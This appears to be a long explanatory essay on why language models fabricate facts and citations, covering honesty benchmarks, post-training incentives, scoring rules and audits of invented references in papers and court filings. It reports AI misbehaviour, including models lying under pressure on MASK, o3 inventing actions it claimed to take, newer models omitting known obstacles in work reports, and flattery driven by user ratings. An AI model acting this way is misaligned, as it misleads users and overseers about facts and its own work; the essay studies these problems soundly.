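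Part of the effect in the mildest setting may have arisen because the test of knowledge gave the model three sample questions with answers, while the later prompt gave it only one. Still, the errors show that even six correct answers don't guarantee another when the wording changes.

When the team added a sentence telling the model to be precise whatever problems the text contained, this corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on facts the model knew, but at most 3.2% of those on facts it didn't know. Instructions can't supply facts a model hasn't stored, though they can help it use the ones it has. The team also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers, and these distinguished the two kinds of error from each other and from correct answers at rates well above chance.

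An error on a fact the model knows meets one condition for misalignment, which is that the model could have done better. Still, nothing in the Java Trench example suggests that the model was pursuing an aim other than a correct answer. A base model continues its prompt, and a prompt about a weak student makes a wrong answer more likely. This kind of instability is a third possible explanation for an error, besides ignorance and deceit.

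If low certainty always accompanied such errors, software could catch them. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested this on base and post-trained models. They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between the two most probable tokens
- how much the meaning of the answer varied over repeated attempts.

The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated correct answers from errors on known facts. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above it. About a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral and at least 0.9 in the post-trained version.

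These confident errors were partly systematic. The team checked whether the same questions led to confident errors in two different settings. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, the overlap was 27% by the first measure of certainty, compared with 4% for random selections of errors. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its wrong answers with the same certainty as the 9-billion version, or slightly more. A system that withholds uncertain answers would therefore keep making some of the same mistakes.

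All of these errors concern facts the model could recall in another setting. *HACK (2025)*, which likewise sorts hallucinations by knowledge and certainty, points out that confident errors can also come from wrong or incomplete knowledge. Neither approach covers the typical fabricated citation, because the model has no correct answer to recall when the paper doesn't exist. The studies do show that we can't tell from a model's confidence alone whether it lacks the information or has failed to use it.

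A model can deny knowing something it knows, or claim to know something it doesn't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples of both from a model before additional training. In one, the model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the question began by asking whether it knew. In another, it said it didn't know when asked directly, then gave a detailed false answer when asked whether it knew. The examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

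### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, which tests for something closer to lying. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it is meant to make someone accept it as true, so their prompts describe situations such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal. They ask about each fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. Another language model extracts the claims from the answers, and a program compares them. The final verdicts matched the team's own hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

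The team tested 30 models, and the results it published for a selection of them differ widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. No model in the selection was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many evaded the question or had no consistent belief. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. When the team later asked models about their false statements, the models acknowledged having lied, which supports the team's claim that the benchmark measures more than mistakes.

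However, the situation itself supplies the intention to mislead, and the team doesn't test separately whether the model has it. A model that writes a false press statement at a client's request may be following instructions too readily rather than pursuing a goal of its own. That is still dishonest towards the statement's readers, and a developer may well consider it misalignment. But it differs from Galactica's answers to Davis and Black, who gave the model no reason to deceive anyone.

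*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models (2025)* lists six types of prompt from MASK, two of which come closer to the Galactica demo. One tests whether a model will invent or manipulate statistics, and the other has it continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. The second resembles the request for an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass. If Galactica had consistently responded to neutral prompts by saying that crushed glass is dangerous, its article would have contradicted its belief in the benchmark's sense. Even then, it would be hard to call the article a lie, because a base model has learned to continue documents by many different authors, including false documents.

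The benchmark does not count most invented references as lies, because it treats a model that names different authors for the same title each time as having no belief about who wrote it. A model can therefore score low for lying and still fabricate any number of citations. Agrawal and colleagues' method treats the same inconsistency as a sign that the reference may be invented, so it is the more useful test for fabrication.

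### Tests that Galactica's weights allow

The closest result in Meta's launch paper is Galactica's poor score on the Known Unknowns test, but that test measures whether a model can recognize questions nobody can answer, rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

Galactica's weights are public, so researchers can apply the methods above to it directly. Its citation format makes the questions about authors easier to ask, because the first author's surname follows the title. A researcher could collect titles that Galactica had invented, add real titles that its corpus seldom mentions, and prompt the model with the opening citation marker followed by each title. The results would show whether the model assigns most of the probability to one surname or spreads it across many. Famous papers would make the test too easy, since fabrication was most common for works with few mentions.

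If Galactica's probabilities differed between real and invented references, Meta could have added a rough warning to the demo with little extra work, because the software already computes those probabilities when it writes a reference. The warning would have missed invented titles that suggest an obvious author, such as the operations research book that GPT-4 made up. If the probabilities did not differ, a search of the model's internal numbers might still find a difference, as one did in Gemma. If that search also failed, there would be a much stronger case that the model simply could not tell when it was inventing a reference.

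Even a clear signal would not have stopped Galactica from writing a title after the opening marker. To act on the signal, Meta would have had to add software that withheld the reference or train the model further to decline.

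## How later training changes the rate of fabrication

Galactica had no post-training, so it never learned to reply that it knew of no suitable paper. Post-training can make such a reply likely, because it rewards a model for more than matching its training text. Post-training is a poor way to add knowledge, but it largely determines whether a model declines, hedges or guesses when it can't recall a fact. Several common methods have encouraged guessing.

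OpenAI measured the effect early on, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Long Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on example answers and human preferences to produce InstructGPT. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%.

These figures measure hallucination in the older sense of departing from a source text. Keeping to a text in the prompt is a different skill from recalling a paper, so the same training might not have halved Galactica's fabricated citations. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT could still make up facts and accept a false premise in an instruction. Galactica wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass in response to that kind of premise.

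Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has reduced how often models repeat popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When a model repeats a myth, its training data often included the correct account too, so post-training only has to make the model more likely to give that account. If someone asks for an obscure paper that the model hasn't stored, it has no correct answer to give. The best it can do is decline, and developers have to train it to do that separately.

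### Answers the model does not know

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that this can teach a model to make up facts. Suppose an annotator writes an example answer that correctly gives the title of an obscure dissertation. The example teaches the model to report the title if it has stored it, but if it hasn't, the example teaches it to produce a specific title anyway, and it may then make up answers to other questions.

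An annotator who writes "I don't know" about a fact the model has stored makes the opposite mistake, teaching the model to withhold what it could have told the user. Annotators usually can't avoid either mistake, because they can't see what the model has stored.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first part of this argument. They fine-tuned a model on question-answer pairs and varied the share that contained facts new to it. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Kalai and colleagues describe the result as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise. This suggests that developers can avoid much of the rise by stopping training before the model learns the unfamiliar facts.

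*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews research into how learning new facts leads models to fabricate. One study found that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, its response imitates the responses to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. Another found that training a model on answers that contain new facts makes the names in those answers more probable, even in unrelated contexts.

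The first finding also suggests that developers could reduce fabrication by pairing unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" in the training examples. They would first have to find out which questions the model can answer correctly, for instance by asking it each one many times, as Kadavath and colleagues did at Anthropic.

These findings suggest a risk in the instruction tuning that Meta's team proposed as a next step for Galactica. Experts writing example answers for a scientific assistant would include references, many to specialised papers. In Meta's tests, the smaller version of Galactica usually got the titles of rarely mentioned papers wrong. Even if the example answers were accurate, training on them could have taught the model to supply references it could not recall.

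Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, and the training rewards right ones and penalises wrong ones. Abstentions are neither rewarded nor penalised. The best response then depends on what the model has learned, and annotators don't have to guess what that is. How often the model should abstain depends on the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, which is zero in many tests of language models.

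### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives post-training because of the way researchers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.5 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the answer has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of a random guess at a birthday. A model that abstains when uncertain will therefore score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

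Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then earns, on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.) The guess at 50% confidence now scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so the model scores better by abstaining. An answer at 80% confidence scores 0.2 and is worth giving. If the target rises to 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points and the same answer at 80% confidence scores −1.

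Some Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT did in earlier years. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the target. If the penalty is not stated, developers have to settle on one level of caution, and no level is best for every test. With a stated target, a single model can do best on every test by adjusting how readily it answers. Researchers could check for this ability by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the error rates.

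Kalai and colleagues propose building these targets into the tests that developers already care about, because they argue that one more hallucination test would have little influence. They examined ten popular benchmarks, covering science, maths, programming and other tasks, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and it may rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer with false details.

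The main citation tests in Galactica's launch paper had the same weakness. They counted only correct references, so a version that declined to answer when unsure could at best have matched the score of one that always supplied a title. However, this scoring can't explain why Galactica fabricated references, because Meta's team never trained it to maximise a test score.

For post-trained models, the argument establishes an incentive but not how much fabrication results from it. In its post about the paper, OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations matter if developers choose training methods that score well on them, or use the same right-or-wrong rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. The paper reports no experiment showing that a new scoring rule made models fabricate less. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, which can change its own training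 rewards without waiting for others to change their leaderboards.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

Kalai and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table give their figures, and the other rows show what the models would score under different penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
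| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini but got only two more right. It would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy, even though three quarters of its answers were false. A program that said "I don't know" to everything would score 0, which is higher than either model's score in the last two rows. Fewer than half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were right, so even that model answered too readily for a confidence target of 50%.

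The penalties in the table are hypothetical, and the models might have abstained more if their instructions had mentioned penalties. The comparison is also between different models, so it can't isolate the effect of any one change in training. It does show that the share of false answers can fall by almost two thirds while accuracy stays nearly the same.

Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Being a reasoning model doesn't by itself determine how often a model abstains. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, two earlier reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unanswered than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might be using the extra reasoning to recognise what they didn't know.

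OpenAI reported that later reasoning models hallucinated more on PersonQA, its test with questions about people. The rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test "aims to elicit hallucinations", according to the system card (OpenAI's technical report) for o3 and o4-mini, quoted by Willison. OpenAI explained that the newer models make more claims overall, so they make more accurate claims and more false ones. The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* adds that the extra answers are more likely to be wrong than right. One would expect this from models trained to guess, though other changes between the models could have had the same effect.

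### Training on what people like

In preference training, the reward comes from people's judgements, and people often can't tell a real reference from an invented one. If they prefer a confident answer with plausible sources to an admission of ignorance, the training makes the confident answer more likely.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) cites a user who said that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to immediate ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and that the model had drifted towards supportive but insincere answers. The same kind of reward can encourage fabrication as well as flattery, because users may give a thumbs-up to an answer they like without knowing whether it is true.

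*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses indifference to truth more directly. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards whether it is true. Liang and colleagues compare a model's internal estimate of whether something is true with its claims to the user. Their index is high when the claims have little to do with the estimates. It is low when the two are closely related, even if the model reliably states the opposite of its estimates, since lying consistently requires keeping track of the truth.

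Preference training raised this index. The model's estimates can remain accurate while its claims follow them less closely, so the result is evidence of a fault that more knowledge would not fix. Carl Bergstrom had criticized Galactica for much the same fault, but preference training can't have caused it there.

Training a model to flatter less doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In late October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed these results only in a chart, without exact figures. It isn't clear whether the change in style caused the extra errors. A user who notices only the more sober tone could easily think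 the model has become more reliable.

### Invented actions

Post-trained assistants also fabricate accounts of their own actions. In 2025 the non-profit research lab Transluce tested o3 and found that it tended to make up steps it claimed to have taken to reach an answer. In one example, o3 said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer, which none of its tools allow it to do.

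The theories about rare facts and limited memory don't explain this well. Whether o3 ran a program is a fact about the current conversation, not one it had to learn from its training text and remember. Imitation better explains the form of the claim, because programmers often write about running code on their own machines and a base model could continue a text in the same way.

Post-training should remove claims about actions the model never took, but it may have made them more common. Transluce's researchers suspected that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning models makes the problem worse. This is plausible, because a reward for the right final answer doesn't depend on an honest account of how the model got there. A human rater might even prefer an answer in which the model claims to have checked its numbers. Developers, at least, can catch invented actions more easily than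 many other false statements, because software can compare the claims with a log of the tools the model used.

By late 2026, OpenAI was testing its models for related behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception in coding tasks and when a search tool is broken, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that its two newest models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

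Such a report can mislead without containing a false sentence. If a model describes the parts of a job that went well and leaves out a test that failed, the user will probably believe the whole job is done. Ignorance can't excuse the omission, because OpenAI describes the obstacles as known. This is much closer to dishonesty than inventing a title is, and it appeared in models far more capable than Galactica.

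### Answers from memory at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one and abstaining carries no penalty, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

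When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, the highest being Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated less, while the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models owed more to higher accuracy. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

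In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience*. Most models scored lower on the new version, v1.1, so its results can't be used to extend the earlier trend. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led v1.1 with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This ranking doesn't include the GPT-6.2 models, which came out later.

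Carbon and Fable got their scores in very different ways. Artificial Analysis gives Fable's accuracy as 68%, so a net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. For Carbon it gives a hallucination rate of 11%. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right, where the alternatives are a partial answer or none. Combining that rate with the net score gives the rest of Carbon's results:

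| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | about 5 | about 22 |
| Partly right or no answer | 36 to 37 | about 10 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave between four and five times as many false answers. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. They score the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is roughly half the credit for a right one. Carbon is the better choice for someone who intends to use the answers unchecked, though someone who wants ideas to check might reasonably prefer Fable.

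A low hallucination rate can be misleading by itself, because a model can achieve one by answering very few questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new version, 4%, but was not among the top three for net score. Those two results imply that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the older version, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything.

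Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, which confuses the net score with the hallucination rate. The article also treats a score of 54 as evidence that the best models are far from consistently reliable. That is fair if reliability means always having the answer, but Carbon lost most of its points for not giving a full answer and few for giving a false one.

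These results are for factual questions, so they don't measure how often models fabricate citations. They also come from one set of questions, which a language model generated from authoritative sources. Still, they show that current models can often decline to answer from memory, and that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will.

The companies' own figures are harder to compare. In the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tests cases that users had flagged. These are useful for checking whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but they are not typical of ordinary requests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also complained that OpenAI doesn't always explain the card's evaluations properly. OpenAI's launch post reported the best score at any effort level, but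 users may not get the level that produced it.

### Answers with search

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test models without web search. Galactica had no web search either, so these tests are the fairer comparison with it, but they overstate the problem for someone whose assistant can look things up. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination.

A model that can search still has an incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading favours inventing an answer over admitting that the search found nothing useful. In OpenAI's similar test with a broken search tool, the honest response is to report the fault.

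Models can also make false statements about the material they work from. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports separate tests for factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations". Separate tests are useful because a model that is careful about facts from memory may still misreport a document, and users are less likely to expect errors about a document they supplied. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

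When a model works from documents, graders can check each of its claims against them. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, where models write documents such as memos from case files. A document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A model can therefore still earn some credit if it acknowledges a gap in a memo, but not if it fills the gap with an invented case.

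## Fabricated references in papers and court filings since 2022

In November 2022 Michael Black predicted that text like Galactica's would slip into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect. Yann LeCun replied that the misuse people feared from language models had not occurred. Researchers have since checked the references in millions of papers, and a French lawyer has collected more than 2,000 court decisions that involve invented material. Galactica's demo was online only from 15 to 17 November, so it can have contributed very little to the problem. The cases with a known source involve assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

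### How often models invent references on request

Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews and checked the 636 citations in them. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Among the citations of real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's citations, and about 62% of GPT-4's, were therefore both real and free of such errors.

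In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test on 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. They asked each model for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science. Software then searched databases and the web for every title and rejected any without a match that was at least 90% similar. Half of the 331,809 references failed. The failure rate was 14% for DeepSeek's model, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 46% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The team checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and found that the software had been right about 392.

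The failure rate rose with the publication year the model gave, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025. Recent papers have had little time to appear in training text, and many came out after training ended. The references that models repeated across runs were mostly to famous papers. Similarly, most of the fabrications by Galactica's smaller version were among works that its corpus seldom mentioned.

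The prompts demanded a fixed number of references, so a model that could recall only six good ones had to break the instruction or invent the rest. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the team reached the models through another company's interface, which may not have activated their full search tools. These rates are therefore weak evidence about an assistant that does search.

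A 2024 experiment more closely resembles Galactica's own citation test. Researchers removed the citations from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest what belonged there. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that only 64% to 68% of the suggestions existed. The real ones had a median of 1,326 more citations than the works the papers had originally cited. Galactica's developers had worried about this bias towards heavily cited papers.

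In a September 2026 preprint, a Columbia University team led by Maxim Topaz reported that 26 models fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked for, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). The 2023 figure for GPT-3.5 was also 55%, but the prompts and subjects differ, so the match doesn't mean that models have stopped improving.

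All these experiments exclude the user, who may delete a reference that turns out not to exist. The rates of fabricated references in published papers are much lower.

### Telling a fabrication from a typing error

Papers contained untraceable references long before anyone used a language model to write papers. A 2021 paper in Xu and colleagues' sample cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which no database lists. The citation gives the right authors and conference, but the real paper's title is much longer and begins to differ after the first word. A 2022 paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but Xu and colleagues searched the complete proceedings and did not find it.

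Hand-checking can usually separate these cases. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used software to flag suspicious references from three conferences on language technology, then searched for each work by hand. They called a reference fabricated if they found no corresponding work, or if the nearest match differed in at least two key details, such as the title, authors, venue or page numbers. Of the 2,950 papers with a suspicious reference, only 295 contained a fabricated one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, applied a similar filter and cut 464 candidates to 30. One of the 30 has a real title and the correct venue but every author is wrong, so a check of titles alone would have missed it.

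Topaz's team automated the process for biomedicine. Its letter in *The Lancet*, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces, covers papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The software compared each reference with the record for its identifier, a number that databases assign to a paper. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the title. It counted the reference as fabricated if none of them listed the title, and as an error if the title was real but the identifier belonged to another paper. The team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 without knowing how the software had classified them, and judged 91% of the references it had flagged to be fabricated.

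In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the overall rate of fabricated references without judging individual ones. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked only for titles that don't exist, as did the evaluation of OpenScholar, a system that writes literature reviews from retrieved papers. Some real titles also fail to match, because the software misreads them or the work is obscure. The share of unmatched titles was stable until late 2022, so the team used it as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models.

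The method assumes that ordinary failures stayed as common as before, which nobody can check directly. But two results support the team's explanation. The excess was larger in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI assistance, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's fields.

### The share of papers and references affected

Every count shows an increase. The table gives the percentage of papers with at least one fabricated reference:

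| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team, biomedicine | 0.04% | – | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Topaz's team, physical sciences, engineering and computing | 0.06% | – | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| Sakai and colleagues, language technology | – | 0.28% | 2.59% | – |
| Xu and colleagues, AI and computer security | 0.8–1.0% | 0.8–1.0% | 1.61% | – |

The second row comes from a study that Topaz's team published in October 2026, which covered 500,000 papers. Two experts confirmed 86% of a sample of the references it flagged, so some of the low 2023 figure may be false alarms. The last row also includes real works with badly wrong titles, which made up 136 of the 739 invalid references that Xu and colleagues found.

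The share of all references that are fabricated is much harder to estimate. Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025 references fabricated by language models made up 0.21% of the references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. They estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for all of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

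Like Zhao and colleagues, Topaz's team drew its biomedical papers from PubMed Central, but its estimated rate of fabricated references is about one-twentieth of theirs. At the end of 2025, it found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly one in 7,700, compared with one in 370 (0.27%) for Zhao and colleagues.

Much of the gap probably arises because the teams could check different references. The *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, so it missed any that a model invented without one. The audit also measured precision but not recall, the share of all fabrications that the software catches. Zhao and colleagues checked titles with or without an identifier, so their figure is probably nearer the truth, although it depends on the baseline.

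### Machine-learning conferences

Machine learning conferences have the same problem, even though researchers in the field should know better than most that models invent references. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from four conferences on AI and four on computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference. At that rate, about 130 papers would have been affected in 2025, but about 235 were. More than half of the affected papers in 2025 might therefore have had invalid references even if people had not changed how they write.

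The rise was steeper in language technology, where Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, including 154 at one conference, EMNLP 2025. They checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's main conferences, so the real number is probably higher. They warned against penalising authors on this evidence alone, because an author may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

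The most widely reported count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. It found 100 fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which reanalyses these data, notes that three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in a high figure, but the rate it found, 1.1% of papers, is in line with the academic counts.

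In 2026 the organisers of the ACL conference checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations of nonexistent works in more than 100 of them, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

### From a model's answer to the published record

Fabricated references go unnoticed partly because they look plausible. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked were fabricated, and all 18 fit the paper's narrow surgical subject.

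Topaz, who had studied AI for 15 years, began his research after an AI tool he was using to polish a paper inserted a fake citation, he told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). The citation passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed it.

An author can start with the right sources and still end up with false ones. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain by two Israeli researchers. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the researchers had given Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers and asked it to turn them into formatted references. They didn't check the result. Most of the dozen or so published references could not be found in public databases. The task required no memory of the literature, since looking up each identifier would have returned the correct title.

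Many authors don't check their references. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 AI users had cited model-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who had worked as reviewers, 23 did not examine references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, and the true shares may be higher because people tend to overstate their diligence.

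Asking another model to check the references does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues gave the same 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the average accuracy was 38%. Random guessing would average 50%, which suggests that something in the set-up also went wrong. The most accurate model identified all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

Journals remove few of the fabricated references in the manuscripts they publish. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and estimate that 85% of the fabricated references remained. Topaz's team found fabrications about twice as often in preprints on medRxiv, a server for medicine, as in peer-reviewed articles. If other journals also remove so few, most of that difference comes from which manuscripts they accept rather than from corrections.

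Google Scholar lists works that appear only in other papers' references, so a fabricated reference can get its own entry after publication. The work then appears to be real to anyone who searches for its title. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their count of fabricated references may miss the most-cited ones, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers cited it.

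In the best-documented example of copying, sixteen papers in Xu and colleagues' sample cite the real paper "AugMix" under a wrong title. Google Scholar shows 220 citations of that version. The team traced the error to the citation button on OpenReview, a site for reviewing papers, rather than to a language model. Researchers evidently copy references from one another or from websites without opening the work, and an invented title could spread in the same way.

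### Sanctions and automatic checks

arXiv has threatened authors who submit unchecked model output, including invented references, with a ban of one year, as reported in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Its moderators already reject a disproportionate share of such papers, but mostly for other faults, since they don't routinely check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv still appear there.

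Journals have retracted few of the affected papers. One, on fertility in Hong Kong, came out in late 2025 and was retracted two months later, and its corresponding author gave up his post as associate dean. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* withdrew an article by an American high-school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review. When Topaz's team finished its biomedical audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. In the team's later study, journals had retracted two of 619.

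Checking references at submission would take less work than correcting papers afterwards. 李 and 梅 report that the *Science* journals already use software for this and told the news site STAT that they had found no fabricated references in their published papers. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 70% of researchers strongly supported automatic checks. Such software doesn't catch wrong citations of real papers, and neither would the title lookup that Meta could have added to Galactica's demo.

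At the end of November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The large audits stop in March 2026 or earlier, so they can't confirm or refute that claim. They show that fabricated references were still increasing up to that point.

### Court filings

Legal briefs, like scientific papers, base their arguments on earlier documents, in this case the decisions of other courts. In 2023 lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit, cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the blogger Simon Willison recalls hoping at the time that the publicity would deter others from doing the same.

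Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, such as fabricated references. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, Vaquill reports. The database has grown by an average of five cases a day since December, compared with about three a day in the preceding six months.

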